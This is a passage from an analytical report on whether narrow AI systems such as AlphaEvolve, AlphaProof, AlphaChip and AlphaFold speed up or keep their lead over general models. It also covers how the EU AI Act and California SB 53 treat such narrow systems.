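
If the tests that the specialist cannot attempt counted as missing rather than as zeros, its average would be 95 and it would come first. The ECI avoids such results because Epoch AI drops any model with fewer than four benchmark scores, so AlphaFold would get no rating rather than a low one. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models that do qualify may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain.

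A flat ECI is therefore not evidence that a narrow lead is unimportant. The common factor describes how general models differ from one another, and it comes from data that exclude systems like AlphaFold. A protein model could transform drug design, or make a dangerous toxin easier to produce, without changing the ECI. If work on the protein model did improve a general model, the ECI could rise, but it would not show why.

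Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A language model with an ECI of 155 could have a mathematics index of 160, meaning it does better in mathematics than its overall level suggests. These indexes can show that a general model is especially strong in one domain, but they cover only language models.

### General capability has no natural scale

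Epoch AI acknowledges that its units are arbitrary, but it treats equal differences as equally impressive, so a rise from 100 to 110 should mean as much as one from 140 to 150. Which differences count as equal depends on the curve Epoch chose. With the slope a set to 1, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark and going from 73% to 88% are each one unit of capability. The benchmark scores alone don't show that these gains are equal. Another S-shaped curve might fit the data about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, while making some gaps larger and others smaller.

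Whether a company kept a promise not to raise the frontier by more than five points a year would therefore depend partly on which curve a statistician chose. A promise never to release the top-ranked general model would depend less on that choice, because general models rank in roughly the same order on most tests.

When a comparison includes a narrow system, even the ranking depends on which tests are in the index. If the invented index had four protein tests instead of one, with the same scores on each, the specialist would average 47.5 and model B only 45.

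## Do narrow systems make general models faster and cheaper to build?

A narrow system can help a general model by making the chips, software or data centres behind it more efficient, even if the two share no methods or weights. Most of the published examples come from AlphaEvolve, which Google has used on its own computing systems since at least the spring of 2024.

### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

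Training Gemini involves multiplying large matrices. A low-level program called a kernel splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, or tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. Engineers used to choose the size with hand-written rules, or with automatic tuning that they had to repeat for every new shape.

Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix shapes that people at Google use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to optimise on real chips, and kept the other half for testing. The rule it found for choosing tile sizes made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule had, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Because the rule changed only the tile sizes, it could not make the multiplication wrong. The work took days, compared with the usual months according to the technical paper, or weeks according to the team's announcement.

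Another saving came from Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are still free, and those processors then sit idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for scoring each machine that could take a new job:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs half the free processors and half the free memory on machine A. The score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On machine B the job needs half the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory, which gives −(0.5 + 0.1 + 5 + 0.2) = −5.8. The job goes to A, because on B it would leave plenty of memory with few processors to use it.

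Google tested the rule in a simulator, including on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and then deployed it everywhere. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The team preferred it to a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

The other early results are harder to translate into savings. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention, by 32% for one model that runs on GPUs, and the code around it by 15%. That lowers the cost of running a finished model rather than training it, and the overall saving depends on this code's share of the running cost. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips, but other design tools caught the same redundancy later in the process, so the finished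 chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues were describing AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of these chips. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that one of its circuit designs was so counterintuitive yet efficient that it was built directly into the chip. Novikov and colleagues didn't report how much faster the chip would be or how much less power it would use, but they did report that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months.

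No one outside Google has confirmed the Gemini or data-centre figures. They concern Google's private code and machines, so an outsider could hardly check them. Davis (2025) called the efficiency gains impressive in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* but wrote that Google had given too little information for him to evaluate them in depth.

Users outside Google have also reported gains. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to try nearly 6,000 candidate programs over three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. Both work for Google, which was advertising the product and chose which customers to quote. Klarna's result still makes it more believable that AlphaEvolve can speed up training. Gemini's gain was much smaller, probably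 because Google's engineers had already done so much tuning.

### How much is 1% worth?

A kernel that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time (1 / 1.23 ≈ 0.81). If that saved 1% of Gemini's training time, the kernel must have taken up roughly 5% of the total (1 / 19). Even eliminating the kernel's running time would have shortened training by only about 5%.

General models also get cheaper to train for many other reasons, so the saving is easier to judge against ordinary progress. A common estimate has been that better software makes models about three times as efficient each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reached that figure from the falling cost of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

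Some newer estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, including the training that teaches models to reason. His 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he calls the figure a guess that could change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets about sixtyfold with one way of averaging. That figure is for developers reaching a level of ability that others have already reached. Catching up is easier than leading, partly because the later developer can train on a stronger model's answers.

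If the computation needed falls by a factor of g each year, a 1% saving is worth

365 × ln(1 / 0.99) / ln(g)

days of progress.

| Yearly improvement (g) | Progress equal to a 1% saving |
|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Ho's range) | 5.3 days |
| 3 (the older estimate) | 3.3 days |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 1.6 days |
| 50 (high end of Ho's range) | 0.9 days |

By Ho's best guess, the faster kernel was worth about a day and a half. If Google had also used all the computing it recovered through Borg for training, which it surely did not, the two savings together would have been worth 2.7 days.

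The comparison slightly understates AlphaEvolve's contribution. Estimates like Ho's count the arithmetic operations needed to train a model. A faster kernel does the same operations in less time, so its saving comes on top of the progress in the table. Such savings seem to be scarce. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between 2024 and 2026, everything other than reducing the number of operations made training only about 1.1 times faster. A 1% gain would be about a tenth of that improvement. The contest started from code that was already highly optimised, as Gemini's presumably was.

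A 1% saving would still be worth $5 million on a training run that cost $500 million, and Google can reuse the kernel in later runs. But it would shorten a 100-day run by only one day.

### AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaChip

AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini for its ideas, so its savings are mostly an example of a general model making its own development cheaper. Google DeepMind's earlier optimisers were fully narrow, but there is weaker evidence that they helped general models.

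In 2022, AlphaTensor used reinforcement learning to search for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) notes that many systems, including neural networks, depend on matrix multiplication. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 one with 76 multiplications, down from the previous best of 80. When the team also rewarded it for speed on particular hardware, it found methods that were typically 8.5% faster than the usual one on an Nvidia chip and 10.3% faster on Google's own chips, according to *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*.

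If a method like that had sped up all the matrix work in Gemini, it could have saved much more than AlphaEvolve's kernel did. But a speed-up in a test may not carry over to a training run, where matrices come in many shapes and moving data can take longer than the arithmetic. The 1% saving that Google reports for Gemini came from better tile sizes, which do not change the multiplication method. Davis adds that DeepMind has conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end, because the team could not extend it to other problems.

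AlphaDev (2023) searched for shorter sequences of machine instructions for sorting. Its routines were up to 70% faster on very short lists but only about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. They went into a standard C++ library, so many programs now use them. But sorting is a small part of training a language model. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos soon got GPT-4, a general model, to find one of the same shortcuts.

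AlphaChip has the most direct link to general models and the most disputed results. It works on floorplanning, the step in chip design that determines where the large blocks go. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* compares this to a game in which AlphaChip starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time, and earns a reward at the end for the quality of the layout. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10, 15 and 25 AlphaChip layouts in three successive generations of AI chips.

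Other chip designers doubt that AlphaChip beats older methods. In tests by a team at the University of California, San Diego, it did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and becomes less likely over time to accept changes that make it worse. Goldie and colleagues replied that the test was unfair because the team had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips, had used 26 processes to gather experience instead of the original 512, had stopped training too early, and had tested it on outdated kinds of chip.

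The San Diego team then ran the comparison again, as a later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) describes. They started from Google's own pre-trained network, used 256 processes, doubled the length of training and added modern chip designs. Annealing and human experts still produced better layouts, with much less computing. The team also found that the score AlphaChip learns from is only weakly related to the finished chip's power use and timing, at least among layouts that are already good. As of November 2025, the team knew of no published reproduction of Google's results by anyone else.

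Google's best evidence is a blind test from 2020, which it can't publish because of the licences of the commercial tools it tested. AlphaChip beat one leading tool by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. *Nature*, which published the original paper, investigated the complaints and stood by the paper. Goldie and colleagues also argue that Google would not use inferior layouts in a multi-billion-dollar chip project just to support a research paper.

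That last argument is reasonable, but it shows only that the layouts were good enough to use, and annealing might have done as well on the same blocks. The critics have the stronger public case, because anyone can rerun their tests. Even if Google is right, we can't work out from shorter wiring and quicker floorplanning how much faster or cheaper Gemini's training became.

### Do the savings compound?

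AlphaEvolve's savings could in principle compound. Gemini proposes better code, which makes the next Gemini cheaper to train, and a better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve better at proposing code. Novikov and colleagues describe the faster kernel as a novel case of Gemini optimising its own training. Koray Kavukcuoglu, as head of the laboratory, has since attributed Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement.

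Savings also compound. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%, and an automated system could look for them continuously. A new chip or model design may make an old optimisation useless, but AlphaEvolve can find a replacement in days. Over the years, that speed could matter more than the first 1% saving.

Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, r. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If AI does all the research and r is 1.2, each doubling makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient, so the same computers can run 2.3 times as many AI researchers and the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.5 instead, each doubling makes the software only about 1.4 times as efficient, so the next one takes longer. Ho reports that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

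Those estimates may be too low because they assume that software improves only threefold a year, or too high because they attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs. Ho cites experiments in which most of a 20,000-fold gain in efficiency came from two changes, including the move to transformers, and the gains grew with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that with computation fixed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 8. A loop that improved only the software would miss the part of the gain that depends on more computing.

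Even a large number of AI researchers might not fix this. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that progress could be limited by how well those researchers divide up their work and put it back together. Ho leans against an explosive loop but doesn't rule one out. He thinks better data and training environments might avoid the need for more computing. In that case, the automatic checks developed for narrow systems could matter more than faster kernels.

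Public records show little sign of a loop so far. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked at seven long-running efforts to make algorithms more efficient and found no clear acceleration in any of them by August 2026. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, five contributions credited to AI accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. The chess program Stockfish kept improving by about 50 Elo points a year, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster.

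One of METR's seven series has changed since then. The exponent for multiplying very large matrices had barely moved since 1990, but OpenAI's AI lowered it to 2.25 in October. That was a mathematical breakthrough rather than a practical saving, but it shows how quickly evidence of a flat trend can become outdated. METR also warns that laboratories may be keeping their efficiency gains secret.

AlphaEvolve's published savings are too small to drive such a loop. After the speed-up, the kernel took only about 4% of the training time, so further work on it could save at most that much. The argument for compounding is stronger for general models that do a wide range of research. According to OpenAI, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored a training process that made text generation more than 15% more efficient. If general models can do this work, a narrow optimiser adds less to the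 loop.

### Money, people and rivalry

Narrow systems may have helped general models more by attracting money and talent than by reducing the computing they need. The founders of several AI companies made their names on narrow systems. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, now run the chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, one of the company's investors credits AlphaChip with cutting floorplanning from months to hours, so investors now use AlphaChip's disputed results to present the company.

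Alhussein Fawzi, the first author of the AlphaTensor paper, co-founded Hiverge, which builds AI that searches for better algorithms. METR lists Hiverge as the holder of the acknowledged record in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Its time was about 23% below the previous record of 2.59 seconds. Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo, co-founded Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build general models. Antonoglou is the clearest case of someone from a narrow project bringing money into general AI, but investors had other reasons to back the company, since his co-founder, Misha Laskin, had worked on Gemini.

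The effect of AlphaFold's Nobel Prize is harder to isolate. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the 2024 chemistry prize, and five months later Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million, its first money from outside investors. The prize may have helped, but the company had signed large deals with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis before the award, and it raised the money to design drugs. Google DeepMind gets its budget from its parent company, so any effect of the prize on general models would have to show up in Google's internal decisions.

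The best-known story of this kind is that AlphaGo set off China's national AI effort. The investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised it in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, where he calls AlphaGo's victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017 China's "Sputnik moment". Less than two months after that match, China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

The match against Ke Jie probably didn't prompt the national plan, because two months is very little time to write one. Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 is a more likely trigger. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* in 2017 that the defeat had made a deep impression on politicians, though they were advisers rather than the officials who made the decision. The State Council had also already included AI in its "Internet Plus" guidelines of July 2015, eight months before that match.

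AlphaGo therefore probably made an existing policy more urgent and more ambitious. We can't infer from this how much the policy helped China build general models. DeepSeek, whose R1 publicly showed how to train a reasoning model, grew out of a private hedge fund.

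## Do narrow systems keep their lead over general models?

AlphaProof led general models in competition mathematics for about a year. Dedicated chess engines still beat general models by a wide margin, and the strongest protein predictors are still specialised systems. How long a narrow system keeps its lead seems to depend more on the domain than on how good the system is.

### Mathematics: from a silver medal to the Riemann hypothesis

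At the 2024 Olympiad, people had to translate the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which took two to three days over each proof. In July 2025, Gemini Deep Think solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Google DeepMind announced that the model had worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together had scored 28 in 2024, but the problems change every year, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The drop from days to hours, without translators, is better evidence that general models had caught up.

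General models hadn't yet surpassed specialised provers. Aristotle and Seed-Prover, two systems that write proofs in Lean, also reached gold-medal level in 2025, according to the paper *Formal Conjectures* (2026). Aristotle already mixed specialised and general methods, though. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) explains that it combines a trained proof-search model with reasoning in ordinary language.

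Competition problems have known solutions, so the next tests used problems that nobody had solved. In May 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, which combines Gemini 3.1 Pro, Lean and AlphaProof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports that it solved nine of 353 open problems (2.5%) from a catalogue of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two of the nine dated from 1970, and each solution cost a few hundred dollars. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* notes that Terence Tao had earlier put AI's success rate on Erdős problems at one to two per cent, mostly on the easier ones.

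The team built four versions of Nexus, which they call agents:

- Agent A runs Gemini in a loop. Gemini edits a Lean file, Lean reports any errors, and Gemini tries again. If a session ends without a proof, Gemini leaves notes for the next session.
- Agent B can also send unproved steps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message.
- Agent C adds an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's to agent A. Lean can't score a half-finished proof, so a cheaper Gemini model ranks the attempts by how promising they look.
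- Agent D has both AlphaProof and the evolutionary search.

Tsoukalas and colleagues used agent D for the full run because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems when the team planned the work. Afterwards they tried the other agents on the nine solved problems. Agent A, a general model with feedback from Lean, proved all nine. Agent D was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. Adding AlphaProof alone made the search more efficient on two of the six problems that the team reports in detail, and made little difference on the other four.

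AlphaProof without Gemini solved none of the nine. Agent A also solved none when the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller Gemini models but kept the same loop and verifier, so the large model's ability must have made the difference.

The team ran AlphaProof without test-time training on variants of the problem, so the test did not show it at its best. That training had clearly helped on past Olympiad problems, but it took 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem in the original experiments. Nexus's calls to AlphaProof used about 27.5 TPU-hours per problem, which the team prices at $60. At that rate, the training would cost roughly $2,600 to $26,000 per problem, though the chips may differ. AlphaProof might have solved some of the nine with that much training, but at many times the price of using Gemini.

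The choice of problems favoured agent D. The team tested the simpler agents only on problems that agent D had already solved, so agent A had no chance to succeed where agent D had failed.

### General models with simple tools

Nexus had also attempted 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences, and proved 44. In *OEIS OPEN* (2026), Adamczewski of Epoch AI later gave the same Lean statements to general models, along with a command line, a text editor and a tool for checking the remaining budget, and capped spending at $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%. The average cost per resolved conjecture was between $6 and $10, while the Nexus team estimated its own average at roughly $10.

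On a random sample of 100 conjectures, models did no better with access to 476,000 mathematics papers or with a more complex agent that could delegate work. They did better when allowed to spend more, and Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the sample with a cap of $200.

These results don't prove that the simple tools were better than Nexus, because the best models were newer than the one in Nexus. Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026, while GPT-5.5 came out in April and Claude Opus 4.8 in May. People had also checked that the 44 conjectures Nexus proved were translated correctly, whereas Adamczewski used the translations as they were. Some of the 147 proofs may therefore be of mistranslated conjectures. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians, so a high score doesn't show that a model can solve famous problems.

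In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) removed the difference between models. Their harness, also called h1, lets a model edit a Lean file, see the errors after every edit and search Lean's library. When Lean rejects a submission, the model summarizes its progress and starts another round. h1 doesn't tell the model how to divide a problem or which approach to try. The team ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on six open Erdős problems for which Tsoukalas and colleagues had reported individual results.

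| Attempts per problem | h1 | Nexus, agent A | Nexus, agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.75% | 35.67% | 71.67% |
| 3 | 79.73% | 63.36% | not reported |
| 10 | 83.33% | 81.82% | not reported |

On first attempts, the full version of Nexus did slightly better. Its advantage comes entirely from one problem, Erdős 125, which it solved in half of its attempts. All sixteen h1 attempts at that problem ended when Lean timed out, which Moalla and colleagues blame on h1's interface. On the other five problems, h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time and Nexus 76%. The average successful search cost $121 with h1 and $317 with Nexus, even without counting AlphaProof. (A single Nexus attempt runs ten copies of the prover, so the costs are a fairer comparison than the number of attempts.)

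With only six problems, neither lead means much. But if AlphaProof and evolutionary search were essential for research problems, Nexus should have won easily.

Moalla and colleagues also compare general models more directly with AlphaProof, on 100 research-level statements with known proofs. AlphaProof had solved 50 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model that anyone can download, matched that in h1 with an estimated limit of 30 cents per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78. Some of the known proofs may have been in the general models' training data, which would make the test easier for them. GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the 2026 Olympiad, so its training data can't have included solutions to those problems. In h1 it solved all six in Lean for about $8 each.

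By late 2026, general models were solving problems far beyond anything AlphaProof had attempted. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster presented a stronger Navier–Stokes result than the one OpenAI had released in September.

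General models also do well on mathematics benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, a record at the time of Lee's analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Lean has remained more necessary than AlphaProof, the prover that Google DeepMind trained to work with it. A proof of 17 million lines would be almost impossible for people to check, so general models need a reliable verifier more than ever, but AlphaProof is much easier to replace.

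### What the bitter lesson does and doesn't predict

Adamczewski and Moalla et al. both connect their results to the "bitter lesson", from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods built around researchers' own knowledge of a domain.

For example, the team behind a system called Numina designed a special workflow for the hardest of the twelve problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. A coordinator assigned planning, sketching and proving to different agents. The team also gave the system a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of $1,000. Moalla and colleagues later ran GPT-5.2 alone in h1, and it solved the same problem for $81.52.

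Harness design still matters a lot. With the same small Gemini model and a budget of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems, while another simple loop called AxProverBase solved 18. AxProverBase makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 allows small edits and frequent searches. People designed h1's interface, but it contains almost no advice about mathematics.

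The lesson is about building human knowledge into systems, though, and it doesn't imply that general models will beat narrow ones. Sutton's own examples include chess and Go programs that won through search and learning. AlphaZero fits the lesson very well, yet each of its trained networks could play only one game. AlphaProof also learned mainly by trial and error, so the lesson doesn't explain why general models overtook it. A more likely explanation is that general models used far more text and computation, and both were useful in mathematics.

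### Chess and Go

General models play chess far below the level of the best engines, even though chess is easy to write as text and their training data includes a great deal about it. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster in fast online games. The same study rated a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero at 2987 without any search, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). Under the Elo formula, Gemini would score about 1% of the points against that network.

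Chess engines normally use search, which makes them much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela in April 2026. Those ratings come from matches between chess programs, so they aren't on the same scale as the figures for Gemini and the grandmasters.

General models have probably improved quickly at chess. In December 2025, the best model in *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3, had a rating of about 758, slightly above an average player. That rating and the 2201 are on different scales, so the difference between them doesn't measure the progress. The 2026 ratings don't include GPT-6 Astra or other models from that autumn. A newer model could have narrowed the gap, but closing it would take a very large improvement.

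In *Game Arena* (2026), a contest between general models, most of the difference between stronger and weaker players appeared after the opening. The models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, one of the most heavily analysed chess openings. They can play an opening like this by recalling what people have written about it, but later positions are often new, so a player has to calculate.

Training a language model on chess data closes much of its gap with chess engines. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a model from Meta's Llama family reached an estimated rating of 2630 after this kind of training. So a language model can represent chess well enough to play like a grandmaster, and its usual weakness has more to do with its training than with what it can represent. Developers could train their general models this way, but they have little commercial reason to because Stockfish is free.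 Part of the engines' lead may remain because no large AI company is trying to close the gap.

Dedicated Go programs should also be well ahead of general models, because they can play unlimited practice games and benefit from search, as chess programs do. This is an inference from chess, and a match between a current general model and a strong Go program would be better evidence.

### Protein structures

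AlphaFold 3 has lost its lead in several areas, but mostly to other specialised systems, such as EnsembleFold, IsoDDE and ESMFold2, rather than to general models.

Tetra-1, a model for text and protein structures from the start-up SimpleX, is the closest general AI has come to challenging narrow systems in this field. If an independent test confirms its reported wins over AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE, the methods behind general models will have caught up with specialised designs in another domain. That still wouldn't show that a model like GPT-6 Astra or Claude can predict structures without special training, because Tetra-1 had to learn to represent three-dimensional shapes, much as the Llama model had to learn chess.

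### Why the domains differ

The three cases suggest some conditions under which general models overtake narrow systems.

| | Mathematical proof | Chess | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | English or Lean text | A short move | Thousands of coordinates |
| Special data | Formal problems and checked proofs | Unlimited games against itself | Measured structures and related sequences |
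| Cost people will accept | Hundreds of dollars for an open problem | Almost nothing per move | Very little per protein |
| Ahead in late 2026 | General models | Dedicated engines | Specialised predictors |

A general model benefits when the answer can be written as text, but chess shows that this isn't enough to match a narrow system. Protein structures are harder to write down. A protein of 300 residues has about 2,400 non-hydrogen atoms, so specifying their positions takes about 7,200 coordinates. A language model could print them all, but it would have to keep them consistent with one another. AlphaFold has layers designed to help with this.

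The amount of data specific to its task affects how far ahead a narrow system can get. AlphaZero could produce millions of chess games, all relevant to the next game it would play. AlphaProof could generate proofs too, but each new research problem may need ideas from a different part of mathematics. A general model has read about all of those parts, which is a large advantage on an Erdős problem but almost none in a chess endgame.

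AlphaFold's training data protected its lead less than AlphaZero's did, because most of it was public. A company could train a general model on the same protein structures, but it would have to decide whether better protein predictions were worth the compute and any loss of performance on other tasks.

Narrow systems may remain cheaper to run even after general models match their accuracy. A mathematician may pay a few hundred dollars for a proof nobody has found in 56 years, but predicting the 260 million structures in AlphaFold's database with a general model would cost over $2 billion at $8 each, the price of an Olympiad proof in h1. A chess engine also has to choose a move in seconds, often on a phone. Prices for general models fall quickly, but small specialised networks also get cheaper to run.

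Three domains are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that narrow systems are most likely to lose their lead where the work can be done in text, draws on wide knowledge and is valuable enough to justify a lot of computing per answer. Scientific programming and algorithm design fit that description. Predicting the properties of millions of molecules doesn't, so specialised models will probably keep their lead longer there.

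### When a general model uses a narrow system

A general model doesn't have to beat a narrow system if it can use that system as a tool. Agents B and D of AlphaProof Nexus do this, and Tsoukalas and colleagues give an example from Erdős 125. This problem is about sums of two whole numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. The problem is to determine whether such sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers, in a precise limiting sense.

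Gemini answered no and divided the proof into smaller claims. AlphaProof proved three of them in about ten minutes but failed on the fourth. Gemini identified the fourth claim as too large a step and split it up, and AlphaProof then proved the remaining parts in less than three minutes. AlphaProof could not have chosen these steps itself, because it has no way to form such a plan in words.

Gemini and AlphaProof together were much more capable than AlphaProof alone, but Gemini could solve all nine Erdős problems on its own. On these problems, AlphaProof mainly made some searches cheaper. A narrow system can still be useful for routine checking after it has lost its lead on hard problems. Google DeepMind now runs AlphaProof on submissions to the Formal Conjectures collection to catch badly translated statements.

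QUEEN, a chess system from Princeton, shows the opposite pattern. Bhaskar and colleagues built it by joining Leela's chess network to a general language model with 3 billion weights. Extra layers let the language model read the network's internal representation of the board while it writes, rather than calling Leela as a separate program. The team left both original networks unchanged and first trained the extra layers on questions about positions, such as which pieces can give check. They then had QUEEN analyse the positions after its best candidate moves, combine those analyses into a better explanation, and learn from the result. Seven rounds of this raised its rating from 1782 to 2697.

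QUEEN, which combines a language model with the Leela chess network, plays almost as well as a typical grandmaster and can explain its moves, which Leela can't do. But it plays worse than Leela alone, which is rated 2987 and would take about 84% of the points in a match between them. Some playing strength is lost when the language model puts the network's judgement into words. Novaknown reports that without Leela, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

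A model that called Stockfish and copied its move would avoid this loss and play at full engine strength. That ability would be useful, but it would depend on access to Stockfish, and the model itself would be no better at chess.

Removing one part at a time is therefore a good way to find out where a combined system's skill comes from. Gemini still solved all nine Erdős problems without AlphaProof, so Nexus's results are mostly evidence about a general model. QUEEN's language model could barely play chess without Leela, so using QUEEN's rating to measure general AI's chess ability would overrate that language model by more than 2,000 points.

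## How do laws, treaty proposals and company promises treat narrow systems?

The main laws and treaty proposals on advanced AI apply to a model because it is general, because its training took a lot of computation, or because it could cause serious harm. Several combine these tests. None covers a system just because it is the best in the world at one task, so a law that covers a mediocre chatbot may not cover a chess program that beats everyone.

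### Generality

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to document them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The Act defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but does not specify how many tasks that is.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a quicker test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine companies since August 2026.

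A model's actual capabilities override the quick test. The Commission lists several models that fall outside the definition despite using 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. Two of its examples, a model that only plays chess or video games and a weather model, fail the quick test because they don't produce language. A speech transcriber passes because it produces text, but it still falls outside the definition if transcribing is all it does well. Conversely, a model that fails the quick test but turns out to be widely capable counts as general-purpose.

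AlphaGo and AlphaFold would fail the Commission's test for the same reasons as the chess and weather models. AlphaProof is more like the transcriber, because it produces text (it writes Lean, and the Commission counts code as text) but can only prove or disprove formal statements. AlphaFold 3 would almost certainly fail too, because it outputs atomic positions, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts it as general-purpose.

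AlphaEvolve uses Gemini and has no model of its own, so the duties fall on Google as Gemini's supplier. Putting Gemini in a narrow harness doesn't remove them. Other parts of the AI Act regulate high-risk uses of AI whether or not the model is general, so they also apply to narrow systems in those uses.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies only to a "foundation model", which must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training takes more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model they release, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

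A protein predictor would stay outside this law even if its training took 10^27 operations. Legislators also dropped foundation models below the computing threshold from the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They acknowledged in the law that such models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but included no similar passage about narrow systems. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The updates are meant to keep the law aimed at frontier foundation models, so they are unlikely to extend it to a system like AlphaFold.

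### Capacity for harm

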